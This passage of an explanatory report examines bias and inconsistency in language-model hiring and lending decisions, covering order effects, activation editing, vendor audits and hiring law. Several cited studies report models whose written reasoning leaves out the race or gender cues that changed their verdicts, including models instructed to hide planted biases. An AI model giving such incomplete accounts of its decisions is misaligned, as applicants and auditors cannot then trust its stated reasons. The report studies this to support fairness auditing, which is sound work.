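| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Even a simple instruction to reason helped three of the five models a great deal. With full thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 became even steadier, while DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve. The claim of near-immunity is based on these two models, and on exam questions and document searches, which have a right answer. With thinking off, the same effects were often larger in other languages. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

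Differences between models explain part of the conflict with the hiring experiments. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared many models as judges of chatbot answers. The answer in one position won 50.2% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.2% with the small Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position. The 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) had no position bias. Rozado's models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might well do better on the same CVs.

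Model age does not fully explain the difference in results, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was among the steadiest models on the exam questions but showed a large position effect on Roy and colleagues' résumés. The task must therefore matter too. An exam question has a correct answer, which a model may pick wherever it appears. Comparing two similar applicants requires weighing one set of strengths against another, so even a small effect of order can decide the result.

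Reasoning does not always remove the effect of order. In Rozado's experiment, the early reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all favoured the first candidate. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives newer reasoning models two designs for a machine-learning study, one of which contains a planted flaw. Like an exam question, this task has a right answer, but it is much harder to find. The models often chose the sound design in one order but not in the other. When the more capable models chose correctly, they had usually identified the flaw, yet reversing the order could make them choose the flawed design.

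Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off wherever they could, so the position effect they found may not apply to models that reason before answering. They reran only some of the job ratings with reasoning on, using two models. The advantage for Black applicants shrank by almost 90%, but the rerun was too small to show that reasoning was the cause, and it didn't include rankings. Giving one model the same pairs of résumés in both orders, with reasoning on and then off, would test much more directly whether reasoning changes the position effect.

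The evidence so far suggests that large reasoning models are often consistent when a question has a clear answer, but an employer can't assume they will be consistent when comparing similar people.

### Correcting for order, and what it costs

The simplest correction is to run both orders of two candidates and average the results. This removes the average position effect because each candidate appears once in each place, but it doubles the number of requests. A list of four candidates has 24 possible orders and a list of ten has more than 3.6 million, so an employer would have to use a sample of shuffled lists.

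*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) varies the order from one pair of résumés to the next and runs each pair only once, which takes fewer runs. This is good enough for a researcher who wants an unbiased average, but an individual applicant's result still depends partly on the order used in that one run.

Averaging across orders also can't recover a preference that the order has hidden. If a model at temperature 0 picks whichever candidate is listed first, the average is a tie, even if the model has a fragile preference for one of them. Yin and colleagues recommend asking many times in each order at a higher temperature. The cost grows quickly. Valkanova and Yordanov needed 600 answers from GPT-4 for each choice among three candidates. An employer with less money could accept the tie and have a person choose between the candidates.

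Correcting for order matters most when lists are long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 160 options in their main experiments, mostly in tasks such as medical diagnosis and question answering. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favored early options. Telling the models to reason raised accuracy, but it still fell as the lists grew. Two other methods each raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points at 160 options. One combined the answers from several shuffled lists, and the other ran a knockout contest in which the winners of small groups went on to the next round. Both methods need extra computing, and Lin and colleagues tested them on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

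An employer can avoid order effects by having the model score each applicant separately. In Rozado's experiment, this also reduced the preference for women to almost nothing. But the model has to read the job description again for every applicant, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, and it never compares the applicants directly.

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, change the model to try to remove the order effect while still comparing candidates with each other. Their system, L3TR, reads a job description and a list of résumés together. Models tend to give less weight to text that is further away, which can put a résumé at a disadvantage because many others separate it from the job description. L3TR therefore treats the résumés as blocks and numbers word positions locally rather than across the whole prompt.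 It also samples the candidates' ID labels during training so that it can handle lists of different lengths from those it was trained on.

L3TR made better recommendations than earlier systems on two real recruitment datasets. Some position effects remained, and Du and Liu add a further correction after training. The system needs recruitment data for training and access to the model's internal workings. An employer that rents a closed model such as GPT-5.6 can't change how the model numbers words, so it would have to shuffle the list or score each candidate separately.

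## Evidence from inside the model

A researcher with a copy of a model can examine the numbers it computes between reading an application and giving a verdict. The researcher may find that these numbers encode the applicant's race or gender, and can alter them to test whether that information affects the decision.

### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of layers that each add something to it. The list after a given layer is called an activation. The activation at the last token of the prompt combines information from the whole text, including the applicant's experience and name. The model computes its answer from this final list.

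An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, so that prompts about women, for example, tend to lie further along some line than similar prompts about men. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. If u is a list of length 1 pointing in that direction, an applicant with activation v lies at the point

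⟨v, u⟩ = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + …

on the line. This number is the projection of v onto u.

A "race" direction found in this way may also carry other information, because a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles, as Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) explain in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. A difference in projections also shows only that the model's activations vary with race. To learn whether the verdict depends on race, researchers have to change the activations while the model is running.

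### Company details that bring back the gap

The fullest study of this kind, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), began with an ordinary name-swap audit. Karvonen and Marks took more than 100 real résumés of IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to signal Black or White men or women. They asked seven models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fairness. In a second round, they also told the models that the job was at Meta, named its locations and pasted in the company culture description from Meta's careers page.

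The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from the detailed results. Negative gaps favour Black names.

| Model | Interviewed, simple prompt | Race gap, simple prompt (points) | Interviewed, with Meta's details | Race gap, with Meta's details (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 |
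| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 |

An auditor using the simple prompt would have concluded that the instructions worked. With Meta's details, all seven models favoured Black names by about 2 to 12 points. Under one instruction, Mistral's gap reached 15. Gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller, although GPT-4o had a gap of nearly 4 points even with the simple prompt. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

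Part of the explanation may be that Meta's details made the models more selective. With the simple prompt, the models interviewed most applicants whatever their name, which left little room for a gap. With Meta's details, the two models with the largest gaps interviewed only about half the applicants or fewer. But selectivity can't fully explain the gaps. Under one instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 interviewed 79% of applicants with the simple prompt and had a gap of half a point. Under another, it interviewed 82% with Meta's details and had a gap of 7.5 points.

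Karvonen and Marks also had models write a sentence or two of reasoning before the verdict. When the prompt included Meta's details, the race gap was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for GPT-4o. When the researchers added a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the gaps became about 7, 8 and 5 points. An employer could therefore test a fairness instruction, find that it works, and then undo its effect by adding an ordinary sentence about a competitive job. These prompts were still not fully realistic, because they lacked the detailed list of requirements found in most job advertisements.

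### Reasons that leave out the name

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from conditions with significant gaps for words about race and gender, had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of either. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4's longer built-in reasoning in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision for 63 résumés, but the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in these cases.

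In one example, the same engineer with a military background got an interview as Tamika Williams but not as Todd Baker. In its reasoning, the model treated government experience as transferable for Williams but as a weakness in a competitive pool for Baker. A single pair like this could reflect run-to-run variation rather than the name. But random changes would be very unlikely to produce a 10-point gap in one direction, so at least some of the 63 explanations must have left out a factor that affected the decision.

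Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions automatically in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model proposed features that might influence a decision and wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers called an effect unverbalized if it was statistically significant and the tested model's reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of the pairs of versions that led to different decisions. On Karvonen and Marks's résumés, five of seven models had an unverbalized preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were about 3 to 5 points.

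As a positive control, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in one model through its instructions. The method detected 85% of the biases the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all of those it was told to state. It also showed that models mention some influences, such as where an applicant lives. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics unusually often, citing one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, Grok often noted an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. An employer therefore can't rely on whether a model mentions race to tell whether race changed its decision.

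### Moving applicants to the midpoint

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the activations of the four open-weight models. They worked out a race direction and a gender direction for each layer.

1. They ran the model on the invented decision cases from Tamkin and colleagues' study and averaged the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary a lot would not dominate. They then rescaled the list to length 1 to get u.
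3. They calculated the midpoint between the groups' projections, b = (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩) / 2.
4. While the model read a real application, they replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose the groups' average projections are 3 and 1, so their midpoint b is 2. For an applicant at 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8u, which moves her to 2 because u has length 1. An applicant at 1.3 moves up by 0.7 and also ends at 2. The two applicants no longer differ along this direction, while anything the model stores at right angles to u, ideally including their experience, is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the race and gender corrections together.

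Setting everyone's value to zero would also remove the difference, but in the toy case zero is far from both groups. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, the Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers. The midpoint disrupts the model less because it lies within the range of values the model normally produces.

The table shows the edit's effect in the test with Meta's details. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, to check whether the edit damaged general ability.

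| Model | Race gap, before → after (points) | Interviewed, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 → +0.6 | 40% → 33% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.3 → −0.2 | 53% → 67% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.8 → −0.5 | 83% → 87% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.1 → +0.5 | 80% → 79% | 75.7% → 75.2% |

Across all the settings Karvonen and Marks tested, the remaining race and gender gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. These gaps are much smaller than those the instructions left, but they are averages over four instructions, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Some of that is probably noise because there were so few résumés, but an employer will use only one instruction. Karvonen and Marks report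 group gaps rather than flip rates, so it isn't clear how many individual decisions still changed with the name.

The edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's interview rate for both groups, which may matter more to an employer than the lower MMLU score. Before the edit, the model selected 48% of applicants with White names and 59% of those with Black names for interviews. Afterwards, it selected 67% of both. Removing only the racial difference would probably have produced a common rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. Mistral's common rate was about 33%, close to its old rate for White names. The method makes the groups' rates nearly equal but gives no control over what the common rate will be.

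### When the college gives race away

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a clue other than the name could produce a gap. They anonymised the applications and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points when the prompt included Meta's details.

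The midpoint edit reduced the average gap to about 2 points or less in all four models. Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction without using information about these colleges, so the edit's success suggests that the models were reacting to the race that the colleges implied. A college swap alone, like the one in Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage experiment, is weaker evidence because it can't separate race from a college's reputation. The race direction might also contain some information about reputation, but it would be a coincidence if that accounted for most of the gap.

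### Equal approvals, unequal activations

The mortgage test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found almost equal approval rates for White and Black names. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England then measured how the names changed activations inside the model, Gemma 3 12B. For each of the 1,500 matched pairs, they subtracted the White-named application's activation at the last token from the Black-named one's, then averaged the differences at each layer. The length of the average difference started near zero, grew to about 1,200 by the next-to-last layer and fell to about 8 in the final one.

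Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and then suppresses it before answering. The amplification is smaller than it appears from the raw numbers. The race-related difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation both halfway through the model and near the end, so it grew roughly in step with the activations as a whole.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used a technique called steering. They multiplied the difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations of 32 White-named applications that the model had approved. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest steering towards the Black-named average turned almost every approval into a refusal. Steering Black-named applications the other way changed far fewer decisions. Steering in the last layers had little effect, but the difference taken from those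 layers was very effective when added at layer 24. The late layers therefore still contained information that could change a decision, although the model no longer responded to it there.

Multiplying a difference of 1% by 40 gives a push about two-fifths the size of the activation itself, far larger than the effect of any ordinary name. The experiment shows that the direction can change a verdict, though it seldom did so in the 1,500 pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann also steered with differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. This suggests that race mattered, not just any change of name. But same-race differences are smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gives a weaker push. A random direction scaled to equal length would have been a better comparison.

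The pattern also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B also approved the two groups at similar rates, but steering it mainly changed decisions on Black-named applications. Llama 3.1 8B became incoherent under steering, so its results are weak evidence. These experiments don't support a general claim that models secretly treat Black applicants as worse risks.

The hidden sensitivity is hard to dismiss, however, because Karvonen and Marks found a 10-point gap in the same model once they added company details to a hiring prompt. The mortgage prompt was as bare as their hiring prompt before those additions. Tripathy and Buckmann could produce a racial gap in mortgage approvals by rewriting the instructions without mentioning race. An auditor can therefore treat an internal test as a warning that equal results under one prompt may not hold under another, but can't use it to predict which prompt will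 produce a gap or whom the gap will favour.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a similar mismatch. They found an "expertise" direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners. Pushing three small models against this direction lowered their hiring rates. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. Applicants' positions along the direction varied with race and gender, although hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The label "expertise" may be inaccurate, though, because the applicants Llama rejected often scored higher on it than those it accepted.

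A difference inside a model is not unfair in itself. A model needs information about gender to choose the right pronoun, and about religion to identify a hijab as a possible reason for an exception to a dress code. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that suppressing a sensitive concept can make a model worse at detecting bias. The midpoint edit is therefore better suited to a program that only screens résumés than to a general assistant, which may need that information for other tasks.

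### Groups that the direction leaves out

Karvonen and Marks corrected for two races and two genders, but evidence on disability suggests that may not be enough. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of invented candidates for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated on each résumé. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

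They also compared ten of these models with their versions from before post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after post-training, and the disability penalty was two and a half times as large. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that post-training pushed models towards women and Black candidates. However, the weight on qualifications also grew, to about 3.5 to 4.5 times its earlier level. The earlier versions hardly responded to anything on the résumé, so much of the increase may come from models learning to do the task at all.

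Wang, Shen and Thaler changed one label at a time and measured how far the activation inside Olmo 3 32B moved towards choosing the candidate whose label had changed. By the final layer, post-training had shifted this effect by +0.27 for women and +0.44 for Black candidates, but by −0.08 for disabled candidates. An edit that neutralised only race and gender would not necessarily correct the disability penalty.

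Editing a model's internal features to reduce one bias could make another worse. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), one way of choosing which features to edit reduced gender and race bias by 6% to 34% but increased bias about education by 75.5%. A different method reduced the education bias by 30.7%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that reducing one bias could worsen others. Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions, although this may be partly because the test had few questions about it. After any such edit, an auditor should repeat the name-swap audit for groups that the edit was not meant to affect.

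A direction may carry over more easily from one kind of decision to another than from one group to another. Anderson and colleagues tested this with TabPFN, a model that shares the basic design of language models but makes predictions from tables. The model estimated young children's risk of a urinary tract infection in one task and predicted whether defendants would reoffend in the other. The researchers found race directions in each task and tried them on both. They measured the race effect as the average change in the predicted probability when an individual's race changed. Steering reduced this effect by 2 to 15 percentage points in seven of eight combinations, though accuracy sometimes fell by up to 5.5 points. In the eighth, the race effect rose by 16.5 points.

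The mixed results may be partly due to the form of the correction. Anderson and colleagues added the same list of numbers to everyone's activations, which shifts the activations but leaves the differences between people unchanged. In the toy case, adding 4 moves the applicants at 2.8 and 1.3 to 6.8 and 5.3, still 1.5 apart. The race effect then falls only if the later layers react less to the same difference at the new position. The midpoint edit removes the difference itself, so it is probably the safer choice, although Anderson and colleagues did not compare the two.

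All these methods require access to the model's activations. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude can't read or edit these, so it would have to rely on the developer. The employer can still run a name-swap audit with its own company description, job requirements and selection rules in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found the gaps in the closed models this way.

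## Records of hiring systems in use, and the audits the law requires

In an experiment, researchers choose the applicants and often the cut-off. An employer's records cover actual applicants and the decisions they received, and a vendor's records can show which people every employer turned down. But records usually hold only one decision per application, so they can't be used to calculate a flip rate, which requires decisions on at least two versions of the same application. They can show that an employer selected one group less often than another, although the groups' applications may also have differed in relevant ways.

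### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

The pymetrics system, which is not a language model, scores applicants on how they play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gives each new applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. About 42% of applications scored too low to be recommended. The employer makes the final decision, but positions averaged 2,404 applications each, so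 a recruiter was unlikely to look at people the system had not recommended.

To look for racial disparities, Bommasani and colleagues used the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that US regulators apply to hiring. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. The researchers calculated the ratio for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They required stronger evidence than usual because they were testing many positions.

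| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Applications to those positions | 115,317 | 39,986 |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 29,320 | 11,513 |

(The ratios in the second row use the rate for White applicants, 58.3%.)

The shortfall is the number of extra recommendations each group would have received at the positions with adverse impact if pymetrics had recommended its members at the same rate as members of the most selected group. For Asian applicants, the shortfall is about 25 recommendations per 100 applications to those positions.

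These 29,320 may not all be mistakes, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Counting only positions with large gaps and comparing each group with whichever group did best also tends to inflate the figure somewhat. But most applicants did not state their race, so the data probably miss many people and positions.

### How pooling hid the shortfall

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny, because they combined all the positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* shows how this can hide a disparity, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and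 50 White applicants for finance. Each group gets 90 recommendations from 200 applications, so the overall ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 1.00, although the ratio in finance is 0.60.

Reversals like this probably explain only part of the pymetrics result, since just 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Most positions had no large gap, so averaging them in diluted the large gaps elsewhere. Even pooling positions within broad occupational groups hid the adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in every group except architecture and engineering. The Bocconi study of résumés suggested auditing each occupation separately, but judging from these records, even that can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

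Pymetrics had also tried to prevent adverse impact when it built its models. External researchers whom it funded examined seven of them and confirmed that the training procedure included a constraint for this purpose. Passing a test during development evidently did not guarantee equal results among later applicants.

### Rejection from every position

The records also show how often the system rejected a person for every position they applied to. If three employers reject 40%, 50% and 50% of applicants and decide independently, an average applicant has a 10% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) of being rejected by all three. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this kind of baseline from the positions' rejection rates, and the observed rate was higher regardless of how many positions people applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, for example, 10% received no recommendation.

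Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days, so one poor session can count against them for most of a year. This reuse also means the records can't show whether an applicant would get the same verdict after playing again. The models are deterministic, so a given model always gives the same gameplay the same score.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with separate systems would tend to reject the weakest ones.

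In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score 939 real applicants. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, but people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs connected with their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance that all would be rejected below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

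The percentages don't apply to language models, which read text rather than gameplay, but the lesson about pooling does because it concerns the audit's arithmetic. The gaps also arose even though the system read no names, another sign that hiding names does not guarantee equal outcomes. An outcome audit would leave more unknown about language models than about pymetrics, because language models add instability that pymetrics does not have.

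### When AI asks the questions and people decide

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a more favourable result from real hiring. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Of those given the choice, 80% picked the AI.

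The AI only conducted the interviews. Human recruiters assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test score and made the hiring decision, so the experiment is not evidence that an AI judges people consistently. It does suggest that asking questions more uniformly can help human judges, because applicants gave the AI clearer and more relevant answers. Applicants also reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview, but this finding comes from a survey, not from comparing the decisions men and women received.

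The result also shows some inconsistency in the human process. Since applicants were assigned at random, the two groups should have been equally good on average, yet their chance of an offer depended on who interviewed them. The change of interviewer is not quite irrelevant, though, because a better interviewer brings out relevant facts.

### Reviewers who follow the model

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. HRD's trade press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review.

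Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard by having 528 people screen résumés alongside a simulated AI, whose recommendations the researchers made neutral or racially biased. HRD reports that participants chose White and non-White applicants equally often with no AI and with a neutral one. When the recommendations moderately favoured one group, participants favoured it too. When the bias was severe, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

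Wilson and colleagues found that participants could be vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant, but only under certain circumstances. The researchers conclude in Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop are not an adequate safeguard.

The severe condition is far more extreme than the gaps of a few points in most recent name-swap audits, so it probably exaggerates how much an ordinary chat model would influence a recruiter. A more common problem is that the reviewer sees only one verdict and cannot tell whether the model would have rejected the same applicant after a small change of wording.

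### New York's impact ratio

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the software every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The city's own example has 390 Black applicants, of whom the software selected 170 (43.6%), and 797 White applicants, of whom it selected 412 (51.7%). The impact ratio is

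43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84,

which is above the four-fifths threshold. For Native American women in the same example, the ratio is 0.79, just below it. But there are only 17 of them, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The city took the ratio from the federal guidelines but not the threshold. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not take any specific action whatever the audit finds. Another of the city's examples includes a ratio of 0.58. Local Law 144 would allow an employer with that result to keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

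The same guide lets auditors combine data from several employers, even those hiring for different types of position. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for each position. An audit could therefore meet the city's requirements and miss the kind of disparity they found. As *Null Compliance* (2024) notes, the law's audits measure only race and gender, so they would not detect the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang, Shen and Thaler found in language models.

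New York City's Local Law 144 does not require auditors to test whether verdicts change with wording, order or repeated runs. Auditors normally work from past decisions, which contain one verdict per application. An impact ratio, like a gap between groups, also does not show changes that cancel out. When there are too few past decisions, auditors may use test data instead, and the city does not specify what that data should contain. An auditor could therefore submit each test application several times in different wordings, but employers do not have to ask for this.

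### Weak enforcement, with signs of change

The law has had little force so far, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

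Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on applicants, who can seldom tell whether an audit is missing or defective.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but they would still measure only impact ratios unless the city changed its rules.

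### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act is broader. It classifies software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, along with most software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them, assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs and inform the people affected.

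These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act requires developers to test their systems against measures they have defined in advance, and to make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. It leaves the choice of tests open and does not specifically require one for rewording, order or repeated runs, though a regulator could reasonably expect a developer to check whether shuffling a list of candidates changes the result. Technical standards may eventually specify which tests to run.

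The Act also requires developers to help overseers remain aware that people may rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since some participants in the résumé experiment were influenced by advice they thought was poor.

### Lending in the United States

US federal regulators have moved away from measuring unequal outcomes in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through rules called Regulation B. From 1977, these rules referred to an "effects test", also known as disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group. A new rule removed the test on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes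 to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The new rule matters most where a model disadvantages a group through something other than race, such as a borrower's neighbourhood. A lender might still face a claim of unequal treatment if its model offers worse terms when only the stated race changes, as in Bowen and colleagues' experiment. It is unclear whether a model's response to a name would count as intentional discrimination if nobody at the bank wanted it.

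The courts may still restore the effects test. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on October 29, 2026, to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

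Neither version of Regulation B requires lenders to test whether a model's decisions change when the wording or order changes or the model is run again. Rejected borrowers are entitled to the reasons for the decision, but those reasons might not reveal an unstable standard. Karvonen and Marks found in hiring that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision.

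## Training models to judge consistently

Editing a model's activations or rewriting applications in one style leaves the model itself unchanged, so it has to be done for every applicant. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so a successful fix would need no such extra step. But the usual kinds of training do little to make judgments consistent.

### Scoring answers together

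Developers mostly train language models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Pres and colleagues observe that both methods score each answer separately, so nothing penalises a model for accepting an applicant under one name and rejecting her under another.

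Training on people's preferences between answers can make a model depend more on irrelevant features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* shows this mathematically for a simplified class of models. This can happen because an irrelevant feature is more common in the preferred answers, or because it tends to accompany something that does make an answer better.

Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that compares the answers to related prompts. Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

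L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

L is the usual objective, x₁ and x₂ are two versions of an application, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them. The function φ is 0 if the answers agree as they should and −1 if they don't. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much weight consistency gets.

Suppose a model accepts version A 80% of the time and version B 60% of the time. If each version is run once, the verdicts disagree in 44% of cases (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), so the consistency term is −0.44. Raising B to 80% improves the term only to −0.32, because two independent runs at 80% still disagree 32% of the time. The term reaches zero only if the model gives the same verdict on every run of both versions. It penalises run-to-run variation as well as name effects, which makes it suitable for an employer that runs each application once.

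### Consistent and useless

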